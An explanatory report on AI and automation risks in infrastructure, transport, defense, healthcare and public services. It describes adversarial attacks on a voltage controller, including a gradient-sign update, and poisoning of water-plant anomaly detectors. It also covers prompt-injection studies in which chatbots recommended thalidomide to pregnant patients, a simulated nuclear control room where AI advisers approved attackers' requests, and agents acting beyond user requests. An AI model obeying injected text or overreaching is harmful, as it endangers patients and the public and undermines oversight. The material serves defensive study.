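| Can people reverse the harm? | Staff unlock an account | A transformer burns out, or somebody dies |
| How fast does it arrive, compared with human response? | A tank overfills in six hours | An aircraft dives within seconds |
| How far does it spread? | One pump stops | Every pump with the same software stops |
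| How soon does anyone notice? | The lights go out | Tap water is slightly unsafe for weeks |
| Does a fallback exist? | Staff run the plant by hand | Nobody on duty knows how |

The size of a single loss leaves out most of this. Suppose a wrong setting does *h* dollars of damage an hour at each of *N* sites. People notice after *t*<sub>1</sub> hours and need another *t*<sub>2</sub> hours to switch to a fallback. The total is

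*N* × *h* × (*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose a model chooses a setting that wastes $1,000 an hour at a pumping station. If staff notice within an hour and correct it in the next, the mistake costs $2,000. If 50 stations use the same model and setting, nobody notices for two days, and staff need a third day to take over, it costs 50 × $1,000 × 72 = $3.6 million.

The formula applies to damage that builds up steadily, but physical damage often happens all at once. A pump may run dry for one hour without harm and seize during the next, and switching to manual control after that won't save it. A vehicle crash is over before a supervisor can react, so only a limit built in beforehand could help. A market loss can be far larger in dollars, but exchanges can pause trading and courts can order compensation.

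### From a false reading to an open valve

*Operational technology* means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Much of it runs a simple loop. In a water tower, a sensor measures the level, and a controller starts a pump when the level falls below a target. If the sensor reports 40 percent when the tank is 95 percent full, the controller keeps pumping until the tank overflows. An attacker can cause this by faking the reading, and alarms that rely on the same sensor won't go off.

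An attacker between the controller and the plant can alter the traffic in both directions. The pumps then receive the attacker's commands while the control room receives normal-looking readings. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) examines this method and mentions a 2025 incident in Norway in which attackers changed the target values in a dam's control system.

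In July 2026 hackers attacked water systems in several US states. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities told residents to boil their water and switched to manual operation. CISA knew of at least 100 targeted systems that were reachable from the internet, according to *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks* (Kovacs, 2026). Nothing suggests that the attackers in Norway or the United States deceived a learned system, and an intruder who can already change a plant's settings does not need to.

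Machine-learning systems in such plants mostly give advice. The table is based on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with partners in six other countries.

| Place in the plant | What learned systems do there | Advice or control |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers next to the machines | Detect faults, balance loads, keep equipment in a safe state | Sometimes control |
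| Supervision of one process | Alert operators to early signs of trouble | Advice |
| Supervision of the whole site | Predict maintenance, recommend changes | Advice |
| Business network | Analyze exported plant data, often with language models | Mostly advice |

Advice can still lead to physical harm. If a model wrongly predicts that a generator is healthy, staff may leave it running until it fails.

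### A voltage controller with false readings

Solar panels make the voltage on a local power network rise and fall during the day, and a voltage too far from normal can damage equipment. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a controller to keep a simulated network within 5 percent of its normal voltage. Once an hour, the controller reads the voltages and the state of its devices, then adjusts solar inverters, batteries and other equipment.

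The simulated attacker knew the entire model and could falsify each voltage reading by up to 10 percent of the normal value. That is enough to make a healthy voltage look dangerous or a dangerous one look healthy. Starting near the true readings, the attacker repeated this step 20 times:

*s*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = Π[*s*<sub>*k*</sub> + α × sign(∇*J*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>))]

Here *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is the current set of false readings, and *J* is a score the attacker designs to steer the controller toward its lowest-rated action. The gradient ∇*J* shows whether to raise or lower each reading, and α sets the size of the step. Π keeps each reading within 10 percent of its true value. A simpler attack took one large step instead.

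With unaltered readings, the controller let voltages leave the permitted range 650 times in 50 simulated days. The table gives the number of violations under attack.

| How the controller was trained | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Against the one-step attack | 0 | 257 |
| Against the 20-step attack | 0 | 0 |

The 20-step attack caused far more violations than the one-step attack but lowered the controller's overall score less. The score also counts power losses and wear on devices, so an operator who watched only the score would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous.

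Training against the attacks worked well and also slightly improved the controller's score on unaltered readings. But Chung and Zhang tested the retrained controllers only on the two attacks used in training, at the same 10 percent limit. An attacker who falsified other inputs or exceeded the limit might still succeed. Few outsiders would know the entire model, so the figures describe a worst case in simulation. Real networks also have relays that protect equipment by disconnecting it when the voltage goes too far out of range, but this can leave customers without power.

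### Training an alarm to accept an attack

An anomaly detector learns from normal operation and flags whatever looks different, so it can fail because of data that entered its training months earlier. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven detectors on records from a research water-treatment plant. They added readings recorded during attacks to the supposedly normal training data, as could happen if an engineer forgot to remove an attack from the archive.

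They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are genuine, with recall *R*, the share of attack readings that the detector catches:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The best detector, a neural network that examines sequences of readings, scored 0.881 out of a possible 1. Its score fell to about 0.440 when the mislabeled samples equaled 1 percent of the normal training data. The table compares it with three other detectors, and the last column covers contamination of up to 10 percent.

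| Detector | F1, clean training data | Attack samples missed, clean training data | Lowest average F1 in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence network | 0.881 | 20% | 0.439 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.848 | 23% | 0.200 |
| Principal components | 0.813 | 31% | 0.768 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.733 |

The nearest-neighbors detector measures how far a new reading lies from the closest training examples, so a few mislabeled samples can make a similar attack look normal. Principal component analysis summarizes all the data in a few broad patterns, so a few samples barely change them. A plant that chose its detector by accuracy on clean data would pick one of those more vulnerable to tampering, but the most resistant detector misses 42 percent of attack samples even without tampering.

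The mislabeled samples and the test samples came from the same recorded attacks, often only moments apart. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hiding a repeat of a known attack than about hiding a new one. Ozbek and colleagues also set each detector's alarm threshold with correctly labeled data, which a plant with a corrupted archive might not have.

### Language models in a simulated control room

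In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) had language models play the five operators of a nuclear plant in a text-based simulation. An attacker could send up to ten messages, either posing as a regulator, manager or equipment supplier or speaking through a compromised assistant. In roughly one in ten recorded attacks, the plant lost a critical safety function, one of six conditions it must maintain to count as safe.

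Adding a safety adviser run by the same model reduced successful attacks in some cases and increased them in others, because some advisers approved the attacker's requests. The simulation does not model reactor physics in detail, and no nuclear plant is known to let language models operate a reactor. The result is a warning about a possible future use and provides little evidence about the risk at existing plants.

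### What the agencies recommend

The December 2025 principles say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. CISA and its partners also advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without human involvement. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Plants should send data out to the AI system instead of giving it standing access to the control network, and staff should check its output against other sensors.

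Human involvement is practical for a controller that acts once an hour, like the one in Chung and Zhang's simulation, but impossible for a relay that must disconnect a line within a fraction of a second. This is a good reason to leave the relay's job to simple devices that engineers can test thoroughly. A manual fallback also depends on staff who can still run the equipment by hand, and according to the principles, staff who rely on AI may lose those skills.

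In their 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners limit agents to low-risk tasks but observe that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defense. Organizations thus seem to be using agents for riskier work than the guidance advises. In announcing the guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) recommends introducing agents in stages, with close monitoring and human oversight. More detailed US advice was still at an early stage in April 2026, when *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a planned NIST profile for AI in critical infrastructure.

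### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two air crashes show what can happen when software with strong authority relies on one faulty sensor. Both crashes were accidents, and the software did not use machine learning.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. When that vane indicated too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. During development, Boeing raised the largest single tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could repeat the movement.

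On 29 October 2018, the angle-of-attack vane supplying data to MCAS, an automated flight-control system, read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

Both crews noticed at once that something was wrong, but working out the cause took too long. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Every 737 MAX had the same flaw, so regulators grounded the whole fleet. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

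As a fallback, pilots could use a pair of switches to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had used them to save the same aircraft, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

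Boeing's revised software compares both vanes and keeps MCAS off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes limit the effect of a false reading, though they don't make the vanes more reliable.

### Road signs and driving systems

Attacks on driving systems can start with a printed sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested altered signs on real roads against the commercial sign recognition in cars from two leading brands. The cars drove past ten times in each scenario, and in 97 percent of runs they displayed the false sign the researchers wanted, such as a speed limit of 5 km/h. The researchers did not measure whether the cars also braked.

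*The Outline of Deception* (2025) altered only the edges of road signs and fooled a research model in close to 80 percent of physical tests when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The attack worked less often at greater distances, partly because the researchers printed their signs on ordinary office paper. Distance matters because a car that reads a sign correctly from far away may choose its speed before it is close enough to be fooled.

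In an older demonstration, from 2020, the security company McAfee changed a car's driving by putting a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to accelerate the car with a tester at the wheel. A newer version of the camera did not make the mistake in McAfee's limited tests. A driver can correct such an error within seconds, but one altered sign can affect every vulnerable car that passes it. A speed limit stored on a digital map would give the car a second source that is unaffected by changes to the sign.

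Outsiders have also manipulated driverless cars in ordinary service. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Stopping is usually a safe fallback for a single car, but it is less safe if the car blocks an ambulance or if many cars stop at once.

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car, in Arizona in 2018, was not caused by an attack. According to US accident investigators, Uber's software detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the collision. It kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber had switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking and relied on a safety driver to stay alert in a car that usually drove itself, but the driver was looking at a phone.

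### Selecting and attacking military targets

Militaries can delegate target selection to software, which searches images, intercepted signals and other records, then proposes people or objects to attack. They can also delegate engagement, in which software aims or fires a weapon, or guides it to the target. For decades, automatic guns on warships have used conventional code to fire at incoming missiles, because a crew may be too slow. Some drones in Ukraine use learned image recognition to follow a target over the last stretch of flight, after jamming has cut the operator's radio link.

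Human approval may prevent few targeting errors if reviewers have little time. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers put its error rate at about 10 percent and said that reviewers sometimes spent 20 seconds on a name. If those figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine each target independently.

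An adversary has strong reasons to falsify what such systems read, and many ways to do it.

| Input | How an adversary can falsify it |
|---|---|
| Photographs and video | Inflatable tanks, paint, camouflage |
| Heat and radar signals | Heaters, metal reflectors |
| Satellite navigation and ship positions | False radio signals, invented ship tracks |
| Phone and radio activity | Handing a phone to someone else, leaving a transmitter in an empty building |
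| Written reports | Forged documents, dishonest informants |

Armies used decoys long before AI, and ship-tracking data has also been falsified. In June 2021, public tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching a Russian naval base in Crimea while webcams showed both in port in Odesa. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which falsified data led a learned system to attack the wrong target, but because of military secrecy, this is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

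The claim that automation can reduce error has support. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and do not have to shoot first to protect themselves.

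In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a returning British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's software, which did not use machine learning, had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the jet's identification signal was probably not working. The operators approved the launch but had little information to challenge the classification with.

Governments and humanitarian organizations disagree about how much human judgment to require. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Commanders may exercise that judgment in advance, when they choose the weapon, the area and the time, so a person need not approve every shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and strict limits on the rest. It holds that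 a machine should not decide whether a person dies, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person would.

Arkin's argument depends on how machines compare with soldiers under the same conditions, including deception. A system might misidentify fewer vehicles than soldiers do on a test range and still do worse once an enemy learns which decoy fools it. A decoy that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive the others, so the error may spread further than one soldier's mistake would. Militaries do not appear to have published error rates for people and learned systems facing the same deliberate deception, so public data cannot settle the question.

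## Healthcare and public services: wrong decisions about people

Hospitals, insurers and benefits offices often have hours or weeks to correct a wrong decision, unlike the crew of a missile battery. But the person harmed may be ill or short of money, may not know software was involved, and may have to prove the mistake before anyone corrects it.

### Advice, triage, prescribing and coverage

| Decision | What the system does | What stands between an error and the patient |
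|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests a diagnosis or answers a question | A clinician's judgment, or only the patient's own |
| Triage | Ranks patients by urgency | Staff who look at a low-ranked patient anyway |
| Prescribing | Chooses a drug and sends the order | The pharmacist, or a patient who notices a side effect |
| Coverage | Approves or refuses payment | An appeal by the patient or doctor |

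Triage resembles the closing of security alerts in that a low rank may mean nobody comes to the patient, even though it doesn't change the treatment plan. Refusing coverage is a decision about money, but patients who cannot pay may go without the treatment their doctor ordered.

A human signature adds little protection if the signer does not read the case, because the software then makes the decision in practice. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared the claims with lists of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process denied nobody care because it covered inexpensive tests that patients had already received.

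### A chatbot that recommended thalidomide

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could make a chatbot give patients dangerous advice. The researchers simulated conversations in 12 medical situations with three small models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They inserted text into the patient's messages in 108 conversations and used another 108 as a comparison. Some of the inserted text was tailored to the patient's situation, and the text used to elicit the most harmful advice contained invented research evidence.

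The models gave the advice the attacker wanted in 102 of the 108 altered conversations, and in 75 they kept to it when the patient asked further questions. The attack worked in 33 of the 36 conversations about the most dangerous situations, which included recommending thalidomide and other drugs that cause birth defects to pregnant patients. A smaller test used larger models and one pregnancy case. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the harmful advice in all five of their conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it in four of five. Five conversations per model are too few to rank the models, and all three have newer successors.

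The attacker in this study can alter messages between the patient and the model, for example through a malicious browser extension. Someone in that position could often change the answer on the patient's screen directly instead of manipulating the model. The attack would be more worrying if it also worked through text that is easier to tamper with, such as a web page or an uploaded document, but the study did not test this. A patient would also still need a prescription for thalidomide, which US pharmacies dispense only under strict controls. The model would be more dangerous if it could issue the prescription itself.

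### A sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of the cases

A medical model can also perform badly without an attacker. The best-known example is a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, developed it with records from three health systems and sold it to hundreds of US hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

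They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it:

AUC = P(*score*<sub>sepsis</sub> > *score*<sub>no sepsis</sub>)

The area under the ROC curve measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alarm threshold they studied, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 who did. Epic overhauled the model the year after the study was published.

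The model only alerted staff, so most false alarms took some of a nurse's or doctor's time. If the hospital had let it order antibiotics on its own, about 6,100 patients without sepsis would have received them.

### Utah's staged approval of prescriptions

Since January 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, a step beyond giving advice. The office can suspend some state rules for companies that want to test a service. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a commentary by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and about 10 percent after that.

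In April the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) lists what an automatic renewal could miss, including overdue lab work, new side effects and interactions with a drug the patient has since started. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more blood pressure medicine, but the software cannot. The pilot continued, and in slides on early results the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another and that the system tended to be overcautious. The state also removed one drug from the list and arranged for outsiders to check the data.

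On 5 October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions, for mild to moderate acne in adults. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces. As ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains, the system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, all of them applied to the skin. Its authority grows in three stages:

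- For the first 100 patients, physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every one afterward.
- After that, physicians review only a sample.

Reports differ on the review schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company, describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10 percent sample each month in the third, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician. Two physicians must independently approve each of the first 100 prescriptions. To advance, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written permission.

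On Zhao and colleagues' scale, the first stage is L3 and the later stages are close to L4, since a patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it. The short list of treatments probably protects patients more than the reviews do, because it limits how harmful a prescription can be, whatever the patient or an attacker sends to the system.

### What the stages can and cannot detect

The first stage should reveal common errors, such as a tendency to choose treatments that are too strong. It provides little information about rare ones. If a serious reaction occurs in a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that a clean record still leaves plausible:

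*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 100 patients without a serious reaction, that rate is about 3 percent, and for 500 it is about 0.6 percent. If 100,000 people later used the app, a rate of 0.6 percent would mean 600 serious reactions. Acne creams rarely cause such reactions, so acne is a sensible place to start, but the same numbers of patients would provide too little evidence for a riskier drug.

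The sample in the third stage works well for frequent faults. If a fault affects *k* prescriptions in a month and physicians check a random 10 percent, the chance that they see at least one is about 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>. That is 88 percent for 20 prescriptions but 10 percent for a single one. Physicians must also review every side effect, which helps only if the patient notices and reports it.

More reviews would not catch every error, because the physicians see the same photographs and answers as the AI. If a patient conceals a pregnancy, neither the AI nor the physician can tell that it would be a mistake to prescribe a drug such as tazarotene, an acne treatment unsuitable during pregnancy. Both could agree on the wrong prescription, so the company's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations does not rule out such errors.

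The stages, like the trial periods for repair and trading agents, include no deliberate attack. Few people have a reason to lie to get acne cream, so a clean record here would show little about AI that prescribes opioids, which people lie to obtain. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to keep test systems apart from live ones and to check that nobody has altered its software. These requirements help against break-ins, but they don't protect the system from misleading photographs.

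The company's own medical adviser belongs to the physician team overseeing the pilot. The state receives monthly reports on the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. But the agreement gives the company a reason to be careful by barring it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm. The state cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

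### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and can reclaim the money if they were not entitled to it. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model was trained on past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials were not told why the model had given a case a high score.

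The model selected people to check, but officials and strict rules caused most of the harm. For years the authority reclaimed a family's entire benefit over a small fault, such as a missing signature or failure to pay part of the family's own contribution. Parents had to prove that they were entitled to the money, often without being told which document was missing, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency the parents used, so many victims may never have had a high score from the model.

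About 70,000 parents have applied for compensation, and the government has recognized more than 40,000 as victims. The national ombudsman criticized the authority in 2017. The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law in 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Five years later, compensation was still not complete, more than a decade after many of the wrong decisions.

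### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which applied written rules rather than machine learning. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it could issue fraud accusations without human review. It compared the earnings reported by claimants with those reported by their employers, and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two did not match. People who did not reply within ten days could receive an automatic fraud finding. Many never saw the questionnaire because the agency had posted it to an online account they no longer used.

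One of the rules spread a worker's earnings evenly over a 13-week quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. The rule assigns $500 to every week, so the claimant seems to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks on benefits. If the benefit was $300 a week, the agency would reclaim $2,400. Michigan also charged a penalty of four times that amount, or $9,600, plus interest.

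The burden of proof again fell on the accused, who had to answer the questionnaire or appeal. The state wrongly accused about 40,000 people and seized wages and tax refunds from some of them. When the state reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made alone, it reversed 93 percent. The agency began refunds in 2017. In October 2022, nine years after the system went into use, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

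### Over-delegation without an attacker

The errors in both cases came from rules and permissions that the agencies had chosen. Nobody deceived either system, and the people affected had mostly sent honest information. Both cases fail the tests of evidence and supervision. Michigan gave its software the power to impose fines without showing that its findings were accurate. Officials in both places could have noticed the mistakes from the complaints, but they treated the people complaining as suspects.

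Michigan's system also fails the task test. An agency needs software to compare records and find fraud, but the software does not have to issue the penalty. If MiDAS had only listed mismatches for staff to examine, the faulty earnings rule would have wasted their time, and they might have discovered the error within weeks.

An attacker could enter a similar system at several points:

- A false wage report from an employer, or from someone posing as one, could make an honest claimant look like a fraudster.
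- Someone who changed a claimant's address could keep the questionnaire from arriving. Where silence counts against the claimant, the attacker then needs no further deception.
- An anonymous tip could draw officials' attention to a family, and the results of the extra checks could later enter the training data of a learned model.
- A criminal could claim benefits under a stolen identity, using details that the rules accept.

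Criminals have used the last method on a large scale. Deloitte, a consulting firm, estimated that Michigan paid about $8.5 billion on probably fraudulent claims during the pandemic, some of them filed under stolen identities. A stricter system would stop some of these claims but would again lead to more false accusations. The agency could reduce both kinds of error by requiring better proof of identity before it pays a claim and having a person decide whether to impose a penalty.

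### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorizes them with safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on health data.

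The word "solely" in Article 22 matters most in practice. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a person pass the score on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make automated decisions easier to use in contracts. That bill is separate from the changes to the AI Act described below.

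The EU's AI Act classifies several uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, setting health insurance prices and ranking emergency patients. It requires human oversight of these systems, records of their operation and protection against attacks such as poisoning and evasion. But these rules do not apply yet, because Parliament and the Council postponed them in June 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the delay at the end of that month.

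| High-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including public benefits and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The current dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The dates were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly gave Brussels more time. People who depend on benefits could make the opposite complaint, since they must wait another 16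 months for protections the law had promised.

A European copy of Michigan's MiDAS would probably fall outside the AI Act, whose definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR would cover it, because it made decisions without human involvement. The Dutch risk model would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, but it is less clear that Article 22 would apply, because officials investigated the cases it flagged.

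### Eight sectors compared

The table rates a serious but plausible wrong decision in each sector on the five measures of severity. "High" means the sector does badly on that measure. The ratings are judgments based on the cases described so far, and a particular system may deserve a different rating.

Public services have the most time to correct errors, but in Michigan and the Netherlands no one in charge acted on them in that time. The victims noticed the errors at once but could not correct the decisions themselves. A slow process prevents harm only if a complaint reaches someone with the authority to stop the system.

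| Sector | Hard to reverse? | Too fast for people? | Wide spread? | Slow to notice? | Poor fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Medium: staff can unlock accounts but cannot recall leaked data | High: a block takes effect in seconds | Medium: usually one organization | Medium: lockouts are obvious, but wrongly closed alerts are not | Low: analysts can take over, though more slowly |
| IT operations | Medium: engineers can undo most changes, but not a deletion without a backup | High: one command can delete a database | Medium: all customers of one service | Medium: outages are obvious, but a planted weakness is not | Low: engineers can make repairs by hand |
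| Finance | High: instant payments and completed trades usually stand | High: software trades faster than people can read | High: thousands of accounts may use the same feed | Medium: price swings show at once, but missed fraud may not | Medium: exchanges can pause, but staff cannot check every payment |
| Energy and industry | High: equipment burns out and people can die | Medium: from a fraction of a second to several hours | High: sites share software and power lines | Medium: blackouts are obvious, but unsafe water may not be | Medium: manual control works if staff have kept the skill |
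| Transport | High: crashes kill | High: drivers and pilots may have only seconds | High: every vehicle of a model can share a flaw | Low: a crash is obvious, even if its cause is not | Medium: a person can take over only if there is time |
| Defense | High: an attack on the wrong target kills | High: incoming missiles leave seconds, though target selection can take longer | High: one decoy can fool every copy of a model | High: secrecy and fighting hinder any check | Medium: soldiers can decide, but sometimes not in time |
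| Healthcare | High: a rash fades, but untreated sepsis can kill | Medium: clinicians often have hours, but not in an emergency | High: many hospitals may buy the same model | High: the harm can look like the illness | Low: clinicians can decide without the model |
| Public services | Medium: the state can repay money but not lost years | Low: letters and appeals take weeks | High: one rule applies to every claimant | High: officials may take complaints for excuses | Medium: caseworkers can decide, but delays grow |

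## Which safeguards hold when the model is deceived

Suppose an attacker breaks into a supplier's email account and tells a company's invoice agent that the supplier has changed banks. A filter might catch the email, or the agent's model might reject it. If neither happens, an employee could still refuse the payment, or the payment system could block it because nobody has verified the new account number. Filters and better models make the agent less likely to accept the false bank details, but they can't stop the payment once it has accepted them. The employee can then catch the fraud only by checking something other than the agent's explanation.

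### Filters and more robust models

Developers can filter incoming text for planted instructions and train the agent's model on examples of attacks to make it more robust. The six agencies' May 2026 guidance, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, says only that controls on inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Removing outsiders' text altogether works better where the agent can do without it, as with telemetry, but an agent that processes invoices has to read them.

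Published results for these defenses depend heavily on whether the attacker could adapt. Kurakin and colleagues recount that by mid-2025, the fixed attacks in the standard tests had largely stopped working on leading models. That autumn, other researchers let a language model revise its attacks after each failure, and success rates against twelve well-known defenses rose from nearly zero to over 90 percent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged across defenses, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7 percent of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8 percent. Some of the defenses that did best against fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive ones.

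Current models differ widely in how well they resist injection. Gemini 4 Argon resisted Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker in 66 of 100 scenarios, but three recent open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each did so in only one. A company that runs an open model to keep its data in-house may therefore be giving up most of its resistance to injection. Hiding the model's reasoning from outsiders also helps. Gemini 4 Argon resisted a weaker attacker in every scenario when the attacker could not see its reasoning, and in 92 percent when the attacker could.

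In a smaller test with Google's protections outside the model switched on, an attacker limited to 25 tries succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. This test also used different scenarios and a different attacker from the main tests, so the result does not show how much the protections helped.

Ordinary code can sometimes stop an attack that deceives the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defensive setups, aimed at extracting secrets the model held. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Application code that checked each answer before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits secrets because the company knows what it must block. But code can detect a fraudulent account number only by comparing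 it with a trusted record.

### Human approval in practice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for other information, and it can affect even the first request a person reviews. *Approval fatigue* builds up over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

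*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how people without software jobs supervise an everyday agent. The 113 participants followed the agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven served the user's requests, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or publicly announcing that the user was traveling.

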